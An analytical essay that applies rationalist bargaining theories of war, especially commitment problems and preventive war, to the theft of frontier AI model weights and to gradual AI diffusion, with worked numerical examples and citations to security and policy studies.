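# Stolen AI models, sudden shifts in power and the commitment problem in theories of war

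## Why states that could bargain sometimes fight, and what a stolen model is

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to ask why governments fight wars despite knowing the harm they do. In the model, two states divide something of value, and either can fight instead of accepting a division, though fighting harms both. One answer is a commitment problem, in which some deal would leave both sides better off than war, but one side cannot convince the other that it will keep the deal later. In the usual example, one state is growing stronger, and its neighbour may fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning, because no promise made today will bind the growing state once it is stronger.

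The theft of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, might shift the balance of power between states. Suppose that developers in one state (the leader) are ahead in AI and that a second state (the rival) copies their best model. If the copy makes the rival much stronger, the leader has the same motive to fight as any other declining power. The strength of that motive depends on how much power the copy gives the rival, whether the leader notices in time, and what the leader could do short of war. It also depends on what would happen without the theft, since AI capabilities spread between countries anyway, though more slowly, and that slower spread may or may not be safer.

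### The puzzle of costly war

The modern form of the theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that wars are costly but happen anyway. Some leaders are irrational, and some collect the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thought both explanations were important but set them aside, because he wanted to know how two rational governments, each acting for its whole country, could end up fighting. He objected that most earlier answers gave reasons why war might look attractive without explaining why the two sides had failed to find a deal they both preferred to war.

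A numerical example shows why such a deal should exist. Sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the winner takes the whole prize, but fighting destroys a fifth of it, leaving 0.8. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to only 0.80 because war destroys the other 0.20. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 0.48 and less than 0.68 is better than war for both sides. If they split the prize 0.60 to 0.40, for instance, A gets 0.12 more than it could expect from war, and B gets 0.08 more.

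If p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war, both sides prefer a deal to war when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. (In the example the costs are 0.12 and 0.08.) This range is c_A + c_B wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon measures the costs relative to what is at stake, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war would do little damage.

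How the two sides divide the prize at the start has surprisingly little effect on whether they fight. Suppose A has 0.75 of the prize today. B, with 0.25, would do better by fighting, but A would rather give up part of its share than fight, since it prefers any share above 0.48 to war. So the border moves and there is no war. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, proves that at most one side at a time can expect more from war than it already has. Even a side that is sure to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A were certain of victory, it would still expect only 0.8 from a war, so B could hope to keep up to a fifth of the prize by agreeing to a settlement.

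The argument assumes that there is some true chance of victory, that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can split the prize finely. The last assumption is open to attack, since a throne takes only one king. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that it often does, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done to share out construction contracts. In theory, the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War could have ended with two kings taking turns. Probably nobody thought of proposing this because no one at home would have accepted it, in which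 case the obstacle was domestic politics rather than the prize itself.

Anarchy, another familiar explanation for war, doesn't by itself explain why some disputes end in fighting and others don't. In this field, the term means only that no government stands above the states. Fearon quotes Kenneth Waltz, who made the argument standard: "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." But anarchy is also present in peacetime, and it doesn't prevent states from making a deal that would spare them the losses of war. An explanation has to add some mechanism that does prevent the deal, and Fearon finds two that he considers convincing.

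### Private information and broken promises

One of them is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. In the example above, no deal is acceptable to both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25, and the Russian and Japanese estimates added up to about 1.5. Japan could not resolve this disagreement by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of the Japanese army, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

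Commitment problems are different in that they can arise when both sides agree about everything, including the odds. In Fearon's model, one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise. That state would like to avoid an attack while it is still weak, and it can offer the other side as much as the whole prize today. It cannot bind itself for later. Once it is stronger it will demand a division to match, and the declining state will accept, because by then fighting would be no better. If the expected fall in power is large compared with the cost of war, one good round does not make up for all the poor ones that follow, and the declining state attacks. (Robert Powell later worked out a more general condition for how large and how fast the shift has to be.)

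The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over oil. War can occur in the model even if no one is greedy or misinformed. The rising state may sincerely want to avoid trouble, but the declining state has little reason to trust its promise not to exploit its new strength, because keeping that promise would mean passing up gains it could take without a fight. The one way out in the model is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength, if it has any that it can reliably hand over or limit.

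A war of this kind is a preventive war, which one side starts now to avoid being weaker later, perhaps years later. A state launches a preemptive attack, by contrast, in a crisis that has already begun, because the other side seems about to strike and striking first is an advantage. Levy, a political scientist who has written about preventive war since the 1980s, treats prevention as one of several strategies with a "better-now-than-later logic" and reserves preemption for the response to an imminent attack.

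Preemption has its own commitment problem, which Fearon compares to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose, in the example, that A wins three times in four if it attacks first and only half the time if B does. A will then accept no less than 0.60 and B no less than 0.40, so only one split is acceptable to both. If attacking first gave any greater advantage, no split would be.

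Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often go that far. The leaders of July 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He gives more weight to preventive motives, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But he does not think that prevention alone caused the First World War. German leaders' fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to take risks in a crisis that they still hoped would end with Russia backing down. A coming power shift from AI might likewise do most of its harm by making some other quarrel more dangerous.

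### What a thief gets, and what stays behind

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers produce them by running huge amounts of data through the model on large numbers of chips, and the resulting weights are stored as a file. Helen Toner (2026), who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that this file is several terabytes for the leading models, which makes copying it out of a company difficult but possible. According to Toner, a thief with a copy avoids needing a world-class team, months of research, and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for training. The thief can also modify the model or build on it.

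To run the model, a thief still needs chips and the architecture, which is the layout that the numbers fit into. RAND (2024), a study of how to secure weights, judged that someone who had the weights might be able to infer the architecture from them. It also estimated that running a leading model of that time cost less than half a cent for roughly every 750 words, so trying out a stolen model is cheap. Using it across an army, an intelligence service and a research programme takes many more chips, because every copy in use occupies some, and the theft does not supply them.

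The thief also does not get the people who built the model, most of what they know, or whatever they build next. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, separate the value of weights from the value of know-how. Stolen weights are ready to use. Stolen know-how, such as a better training method, provides no immediate capability, but a state with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to successive generations of models. They note that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen model does not improve by itself, so unless the thief can develop it further, the original owner will soon have something better.

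How much know-how a thief would gain from the weights is less clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them. In a short, informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee thinks that a thief would learn the architecture and little else unless the company had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too. If so, thefts of weights alone may be rare.

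Stealing a model's weights leaves the owner's copy in place. A state whose model is stolen can still do everything it could do before, and only its advantage shrinks. By contrast, losing a fortress to an enemy makes a state weaker as well as making the enemy stronger.

In distillation, a developer puts a great many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers, without obtaining the original's weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Toner reported that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to distillation attempts by three Chinese firms. She told the senators that distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of training but does not let it steal a whole model, and she thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese firms keep up. Five months later,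 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, took a stronger line. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Even on the agencies' account, the companies still had to train models of their own.

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them. RAND points out that guarding particular copies then has no value. Open release also limits the value of stealing other models, because a rival gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best one it could have downloaded for free.

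### Theft compared with slow spread

Gradual diffusion is the spread of a capability over months or years through research, hiring, publication, open models and distillation. Theft differs in how large, fast and visible the change is, and in who chooses when it happens.

Stealing a model transfers all of its abilities at once, while diffusion transfers them piece by piece. Over several years, though, diffusion may transfer more power than a single theft, because researchers who change jobs take with them ideas that can improve every later model.

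Copying five terabytes at a gigabit per second takes only about eleven hours. But in the bargaining model, what matters is how fast the odds of winning a war change, which depends on how soon the rival can put the stolen model to military or economic use. This might take weeks for a rival with plenty of idle chips, but without them it could take so long that the theft would look much like diffusion.

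Much of diffusion happens in public. Papers appear, companies release models, and outsiders test them, so the leader can follow roughly how far behind the rival is. (Distillation is partly an exception, since the firms that do it disguise their accounts.) Theft is harder to see, because the thief hides and the owner still has the model. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary of work by Debs and Monteiro, explains that when everyone can see a military investment that pays off only later, the threat of attack deters the investment and no war occurs. On that argument, preventive war happens when states are unsure whether a rival has made such an investment, and a hidden theft is an extreme case of that uncertainty.

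Nobody really chooses when diffusion happens, because it results from many people's decisions, a good number of them made in the leader's own companies. With theft, the rival decides when to copy the AI model and when to start using it. Fearon's simple model doesn't include this choice, because the shift in power arrives on a date that both sides know and neither controls. A rival that can choose might wait until the leader is busy elsewhere. It might also decide not to steal if it expected the leader to find out and respond, so the leader's threats could matter before the theft as well as after it.

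### Before the theft, after the copying, and after the shift

The reasons for war also change as a theft progresses. Suppose the leader is side A, with its 0.6 chance of winning, and the two states have agreed on a split of 0.60 to 0.40. Suppose too that the stolen model, once in full use, would cut the leader's chance to 0.4.

Before any theft, the leader can only fear that one will happen. It could attack to destroy the rival's means of stealing or using a model, but it would then suffer the full losses of a war to prevent a theft that might fail or that the rival might never try. It can also guard the file better, which costs far less.

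The commitment problem applies in full between the copying and the use of the model, when the rival has the file but not yet the power. The rival could promise to leave the leader its 0.60, and both would gain if the promise held, but a rival at full strength would have no reason to keep it. A leader that fights then can still expect 0.48, while one that waits may have to settle for as little as 0.32. The length of this interval depends on the rival's chips and engineers. The leader can act in it only if it knows about the theft and an attack would stop the rival from using its copy.

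The rise in the rival's power is a fait accompli, completed before the leader could act against it. War is now worth 0.32 to the leader and 0.48 to the rival. The rival demands more than the old split gave it, but both sides would do better with any new split that leaves the leader between 0.32 and 0.52 than by fighting. That range is exactly as wide as it was before the theft. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* gives the general rule that states reach a settlement after a power shift because war is costly. The leader has lost a good deal, but it would lose more by fighting. A settlement could still fail if the stolen model sped up the rival's own AI research so much that the leader expected a second shift, which would bring back the preventive motive. It could also fail if the two sides disagreed about how far the odds had moved, which would put them in the position of Russia and Japan in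 1904.

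## The view that a theft is the sudden shift that makes war attractive

A leader that discovers a theft early may have only weeks or months before the rival puts its copy to use. On one view this is especially dangerous, because the rival is about to gain a lot of power in a single step and can do little beforehand to compensate the leader. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large such a step has to be before war becomes unavoidable. He was writing about territory and armies, but the four quantities in his condition also have a meaning when the new power comes from a stolen AI model.

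### How large the jump has to be

The two states now divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in every period from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share d of it. The states value a prize next period at δ times the same prize today, where δ is the discount factor. The endless series of prizes is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20 if δ is 0.95.

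Let p be the rising side's chance of winning a war today, and p + Δ its chance from the next period on. After a theft the rising side is the rival, so the leader's chance today is 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.3 and war would destroy a fifth of a total value of 20, so d is 0.2. A leader that attacks now can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2. War is worth only 4.8 to the rival, so the rival will offer a great deal to prevent it.

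As in Fearon's model, the rival can offer the leader the whole prize today but cannot commit to the terms it will accept later. Once its chance of winning has risen to p + Δ, it can expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period from a war, and it will refuse any deal that gives it less. Both sides know this in advance, so the most the leader can count on in each later period is the remainder, 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

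If a theft raises the rival's chance by 0.4, to 0.7, the rival will later insist on at least 0.56, and the leader can keep at most 0.44. Peace is then worth no more than 1 + 0.95 × 0.44 × 20 = 9.36 to the leader. War is worth 11.2, so the leader fights. If the theft raises the rival's chance by only 0.2, the leader can keep up to 0.60 in later periods. Peace can then be worth as much as 12.4, and a deal is possible.

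In symbols, the leader fights if

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ, collect terms, and the condition becomes

δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d.

The left side measures how much more the rival could get from a war by waiting one period. The right side is the amount saved by avoiding war. The table gives both values for the two thefts.

| Jump in the rival's chance (Δ) | Rival's gain from waiting | What peace saves (d) | Outcome |
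|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.292 | 0.2 | War |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 | A deal is possible |

The war that follows the larger jump leaves both sides worse off than a permanent split of 0.60 to the leader and 0.40 to the rival. The split would be worth 12 to the leader and 8 to the rival, compared with 11.2 and 4.8 from fighting. But the rival would not keep to the split once it could get 0.56 per period by force.

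For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the starting odds no longer matter and the condition is that Δ exceeds d/(1 − d). With d at 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, or about 0.28 if δ is 0.95. The threshold rises quickly as war becomes more destructive. If war destroys 40% of the prize, the rival's chance has to jump by 0.67, and if it destroys half, no jump is large enough. A war between nuclear powers could easily be that destructive, which is a reason to doubt that the condition would ever hold between them.

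In another respect, the condition may make peace look easier than it is. Powell lets the declining side make the offers, so after the shift it keeps everything that peace saves. If the two sides split those savings evenly instead, a jump of 0.2 would leave the leader with 0.50 per period rather than 0.60. Peace would then be worth only 10.5 to it, and it would fight. Above the threshold, no credible deal can prevent war, but a smaller jump can still cause war if the leader expects its stronger rival to bargain hard.

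Better information doesn't remove the problem, and can make war more likely. Powell points out that in the standard models of private information, two states that knew everything about each other would never fight. He thinks this gives an odd account of the outbreak of war in 1939. Britain had been unsure of Hitler's aims for years and had made repeated concessions to find out what would satisfy him. It went to war after becoming more confident about what he wanted. A few days earlier Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." A leader whose spies found out exactly what a rival had stolen, and how well it worked, might likewise become more willing to attack.

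### First strikes and concessions

Fearon treated preventive war, first-strike advantages and bargaining over sources of power as separate commitment problems. Powell shows that all three can cause war through the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

Suppose that attacking first adds f to a state's chance of winning and that being attacked first subtracts f. A state that negotiates lets the other side strike first, which would make its chance of winning 2f lower than if it had attacked first. This is a power shift, even though neither side has acquired new weapons. For patient states, war follows if 2f is greater than d/(1 − d).

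Advanced AI might also bring shifts of this kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a worry that AI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also report Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, but add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. If so, a theft could give the leader reason to hurry both because the rival would grow stronger over the coming months and because the rival might strike first.

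Concessions can also shift power when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength, as in Powell's examples of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Fearon had proved that if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the two sides never fight. One of them gives way a little at a time, even though it knows that each concession will lead to further demands.

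War becomes possible if a concession abruptly changes the odds of winning, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, any such jump is enough if the states are patient, because the cost of war is a fixed sum that is tiny compared with an endless series of prizes. In Powell's version, war destroys a share of every future prize, so the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before. A rival with stolen weights but too few chips might demand that the leader lift its limits on chip exports. Selling a few chips at a time would change the odds gradually, while a single sale large enough to deploy the stolen model everywhere might change them abruptly.

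The same article also gives a reason for war that does not depend on a sudden shift. Maintaining forces to deter an enemy costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying that cost forever. President Eisenhower appears to have weighed this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. A theft could raise the cost of deterrence, since a state that had counted on a comfortable lead would have to spend much more to stay safe.

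### Why a thief's promise is worth little

A theft meets the condition only if the stolen model greatly shifts the odds of winning a war within one period and the rival cannot give that gain back. If the same gain takes years to arrive, the rival can make concessions along the way, so the one-step calculation no longer applies.

The case for a large jump rests mainly on AI that can do AI research. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems could help to build better ones, which would in turn build better ones still, until one state had a decisive advantage over its rivals. A thief that copied a model early in this process, and had the chips to use it, would gain that model's abilities and a share in whatever followed. Rendall and colleagues also mention analysts who think that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. If the advantage is both very valuable and easy to steal,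 the leader might fight to keep it.

Fearon's solution was for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. A state can hand back a province or dismantle a factory while inspectors watch. A thief that offered to delete a stolen model could not easily show that it had no other copies, and it would lose little by deleting one copy if it had kept another. Chips are easier to find and count, so a promise to limit the chips that run the model might be more credible than a promise to delete it.

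Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a closely related promise. In their case the rising power is the United States, which expects to acquire AI strong enough to threaten other countries' survival and wants to convince them that it would not use it that way. They find two difficulties. First, the gains from breaking the promise may be much larger than any penalty that seems heavy today. Very fast economic growth, for instance, could make a forfeit of many billions look trivial. Second, governments change, and a state that means its promise now may have different or more ambitious leaders by the time it has the power.

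In the formal model, the rising state suffers a penalty, such as damage to its reputation, if it breaks its promise not to exploit its new power. An aggressive government will keep the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from breaking it. Accepting a loss in advance doesn't show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive government gains even more from preventing an attack and so will accept at least as large a loss. The possibility of a change of government also limits how far a promise can reassure the threatened state. If that state would lose 0.2 from a war now and 1 from exploitation later, it will attack whenever it believes the rising state has more than a 20% chance of turning aggressive.

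A thief would probably find it harder to reassure others than the United States does in this example. Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible, and being caught stealing damages whatever reputation a state had. But they also expect real governments to be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage and whether the other side would abuse it. Under that uncertainty, a promise can work without being fully convincing, as long as it lowers the leader's fear enough to make waiting the better choice.

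### Which side would attack

The most direct study of preventive war over AI is Burdette and Demelash's (2025) working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which they revised as the RAND report *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what governments would do if progress continued quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They do not address whether or when anyone will build it.

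They identify four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes from the report:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well the different means of preventing it would work
- what those means would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict in which a stronger rival makes excessive demands without invading

The first and third correspond roughly to Δ and d in Powell's condition. The fourth is close to the leader's estimate of what peace would be worth after the shift. His model has no counterpart to the second, because it assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently and the winner keeps everything. A leader that bombed a rival's data centres might destroy the chips but leave the stolen file intact, in which case it would have fought a war without preventing the shift.

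Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one. According to the passages in Clark, war is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its advantage for a long time.

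This supports the view that theft is dangerous, because a leader with a monopoly is the state that a theft would hurt most. Powell's condition suggests one reason for the ordering, which is that a state that is far behind has less to lose. Suppose a laggard has a 0.3 chance of winning a war and expects the leader's next model to reduce that chance to zero. The leader is now the rising side, with p at 0.7 and Δ at 0.3. The left side of the condition is 0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.20, exactly equal to d, so the laggard gains nothing by fighting even though it expects to lose any chance of winning later. A leader with a 0.7 chance has more to lose, and it will fight if it expects a theft to reduce that chance by more than about 0.28.

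This calculation counts survival as another share of the prize, but governments may not. Patell and Guest think that a state that feared for its existence might risk nuclear escalation to stop a rival from acquiring powerful AI. If they are right, the laggard could be as dangerous as the leader. They also note that published opinions on the chance of preventive war vary widely, with Burdette and his co-authors at the low end and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

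In a separate article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Burdette and three colleagues treat preventive war as one of six ways AI could lead to war. According to RAND's summary, they think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attack, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further. The finding that favours this view, that the leader of an AI race is the more likely attacker, is therefore about relative risk, since the same researchers do not expect such a war.

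The finding also depends on the leader having a monopoly. A leader only a few months ahead would soon lose its advantage even without a theft, so a war would gain it very little time. Governments' beliefs may matter as much as the facts. Clark warns that advisers who convince a president that AGI will be immensely powerful could also convince him that it is worth a war.

### The theft of Agent-2

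*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a theft in detail, in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal.

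China waits before stealing a model. By early 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research on better training methods. Agent-2 is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans, and it runs in thousands of copies. OpenBrain shows it to American officials in February. China then orders the theft, and its agents copy the weights in under two hours with help from someone who has legitimate access. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The evidence clearly indicates that a state was responsible.

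The American government reacts after the model is copied but before it is in use. It puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a single well-defended zone with no outside connections. DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, but neither starts a war.

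The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, since its writers chose every step. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they warn that their forecasts become much less certain after 2026. They do not give the odds of a war before and after the theft, so readers cannot check the story against Powell's threshold. The shift in power might also be small, because in March, a month after the theft, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to develop the better Agent-3, which puts DeepCent behind again.

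The forces around Taiwan may be more worrying. Months before the theft in *AI 2027*, some Chinese officials are discussing a blockade or an invasion of the island to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. Once both militaries have moved closer, any advantage from striking first adds to the theft's effect on the balance of power. A theft too small to cause a war by itself could then help to start one over Taiwan.

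## The view that gradual diffusion is no safer

A government that fears the sudden effect of a theft may be no safer if its rival gains the same capability by gradual diffusion. In Powell's one-step condition, the whole shift in power arrives in a single period. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, lets the shift play out over any number of periods and finds that a fairly slow shift can cause a war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay.

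### A shift spread over four years

Suppose diffusion raises the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7, as the theft did, but in four steps of 0.1 a year. War still destroys a fifth of the prize, and δ is still 0.95. As before, fighting at once is worth 11.2 to the leader. The best peace the rival could offer would give the leader the whole prize for four years, which is worth 3.71 today. After that the rival would insist on 0.56 a year, leaving the leader 0.44 a year, which is worth 7.17 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 10.88 to the leader, which is less than 11.2, so the leader fights.

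Powell's condition does not predict this war if the leader applies it to one year at a time. In the first year the rival's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and its gain from waiting is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.064, far below the 0.2 that peace saves. The gains in the next three years are 0.060, 0.056 and 0.052. A leader who tests each year separately assumes that the shift will stop at the end of that year, and so compares one year's loss with everything that peace will ever save. But peace saves that amount only once, and the four losses together exceed it.

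Krainin's condition for war covers the whole shift. It is a sufficient condition, meaning that war must follow if it holds. In Powell's terms, whatever the rival will be able to get by force n periods from now is out of the leader's reach, however generous the rival is in the meantime. If Δ is the total shift over n periods, war follows when

δⁿ(p + Δ)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d.

When n is 1, this is Powell's condition. A longer shift changes only the first term, which shrinks because the rival reaches full strength later. The table shows how long the shift from 0.3 to 0.7 can take and still cause a war.

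| Discount factor (δ) | Years until a prize counts for half as much | Longest shift that causes war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 years |
| 0.95 | 14 | 4 years |
| 0.98 | 34 | 11 years |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 years |

### What a theft adds

The length of the shift enters the condition only through δⁿ, so the effect of speed depends on how patient the leader is. A four-year shift has about the same effect for a leader with a δ of 0.95 as a twenty-year shift has for a leader with a δ of 0.99. Differences of less than a year hardly matter for either. If a stolen model took full effect within a month, the rival's gain from waiting would be about 0.32, compared with 0.29 if it took a year, and both are well above 0.2.

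Whether a theft creates a motive for war therefore depends on how soon the rival would have gained the same capability through diffusion. If diffusion would have taken three years, a leader with a δ of 0.95 already had reason to attack before the theft, which makes that reason only somewhat stronger. If it would have taken ten years, the theft rules out a deal that was previously possible.

Diffusion can also be more dangerous than theft. Suppose a stolen model raises the rival's chance of winning a war by only 0.2, because the rival cannot improve it, while several years of hiring and published research would raise it by 0.4. A deal is still possible if the rival gains only from the theft, but not if diffusion produces the larger shift within four years. A leader that put all its effort into guarding the weights would then be protecting itself against the smaller shift.

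### Wars that come late

Krainin's second result is easiest to see when the balance of power stays constant for years before it shifts. Suppose both states expect the rival's chance of winning a war to stay at 0.3 for ten years and then jump to 0.7, perhaps because the rival is building chip factories that will all open at about the same time. Waiting doesn't worsen the leader's odds during those ten years, and each year of peace saves a fifth of that year's prize, so the leader waits and attacks just before the jump. A decade of peace would therefore be poor evidence that the two states had found a way to avoid war over the shift.

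When a rival rises steadily, the leader's motive to attack is strongest at the beginning and weakens every year, because less of the shift remains to be prevented. A leader that did not attack during the first half of the shift is therefore unlikely to attack during the second. The danger returns if the rise speeds up, as it might if AI systems began to do much of the rival's AI research.

In *Putin's Preventive War*, Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, interprets the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a war to stop a gradual shift in power. According to the summary in India's World, Posen argues that Russian leaders saw Ukraine's growing military strength and closer ties with NATO as a future danger, and thought they had only a short time left to act. On this account, the full invasion came years after the shift began. But the case is weak support for the theory, because Posen treats the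 theory as valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts. His article shows that the invasion can be explained this way, but it does not rule out other explanations, such as a bid for empire.

### The older theory of power transitions

The idea that slow changes in power lead to war is older than the bargaining model. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, cites A. F. K. Organski's 1958 argument that industrial growth changes the distribution of power faster than the international order adjusts to it. Organski and his successors focused mainly on power transitions, in which a rising state overtakes the dominant one. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, say that today's China is routinely compared with the Germany of a century ago.

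In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow turned this idea into a model in which the rising state decides when to challenge the declining one, which then either fights or gives in. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, works through the declining state's decision. If it fights, it locks in a position based on its current odds of winning but suffers the losses of war. If it gives in, it avoids those losses but has to make larger and larger concessions as its power declines. It therefore resists while much of its decline is still ahead and gives in after a critical date. Less destructive wars and faster declines both move that date later.

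The rising state can avoid a war by waiting for this date. According to Kim and Morrow's calculations over typical values, it is more willing to fight early if it dislikes the existing order, accepts risk easily, and expects war to do it little harm. Other things being equal, it is also more willing if it is growing slowly, because it gains less by waiting. A rival that expected to catch up only after decades might therefore prefer to attack now, which is a separate reason to doubt that diffusion is safer than theft.

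Kim and Morrow argued that a rise to 70% of the declining state's capabilities should have the same kind of effect as a rise to 100% or 130%, so the moment of overtaking is not special. Levy agrees that a limited shift can be enough to provoke military action. Kim and Morrow also rejected the idea that grievances build up during a transition until they cause a great war, because states that see a shift coming should settle grievances as they go, and no state starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, transitions cause small wars, and some of these grow when other powers join in, as Austria's war on Serbia did in 1914.

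Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, pointed out that Kim and Morrow's model rules out preventive war by assumption, because the declining state can fight only after the rising state has challenged it. Krainin combined the long time scale of the older theory with a declining state that is free to attack first.

### When the leader controls the pace

The main theoretical argument that slow change is safe comes from the same article, in which Fearon proves that two states never fight if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. In his model, the territory a state holds this year determines its chance of winning a war next year. Each year one state demands the most that the other would give up rather than fight.

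Suppose the rival makes the demands and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the prize. If δ is 0.95 and war would cost the leader 4, a fifth of the total value of 20, the rival can demand an extra 0.01 of the prize each year. Starting from 0.3, it would take seventy years to get everything. With more patience, at a δ of 0.99, and war still costing a fifth of the total, the yearly demand falls to 0.002. Patience therefore slows the shift in power in this model, whereas in Krainin's it makes a given shift more dangerous.

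The two results are compatible because the shifts have different causes. In Fearon's model, the rival grows stronger only through concessions that the leader can refuse at any point, whereas in Krainin's it grows stronger whatever the leader does. AI diffusion involves both kinds of shift. A government can approve chip exports in small amounts, watch the effect and stop. It has much less control over what researchers learn from published papers or take with them when they change jobs. The part the government controls resembles Fearon's model and should not lead to war, while the rest can build up as Krainin describes.

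Smooth change doesn't guarantee the leader a good outcome either. In Fearon's model, if each extra bit of territory adds less and less to a strong state's odds of winning a war, the concessions usually end at a stable and roughly equal division. If each bit adds more than the last, the weaker state loses nearly everything over time, without a war. AI that helps to build better AI could produce such increasing returns, and a leader might then lose more in peace than its first small concessions suggest.

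A sudden jump in the odds can still cause a war. Fearon imagines two capitals separated by a river, with each state secure as long as it holds its own bank. If one state grows somewhat stronger and is dissatisfied with the river as the border, the other may fight rather than give up the first strip of land, because losing it would mean losing the war.

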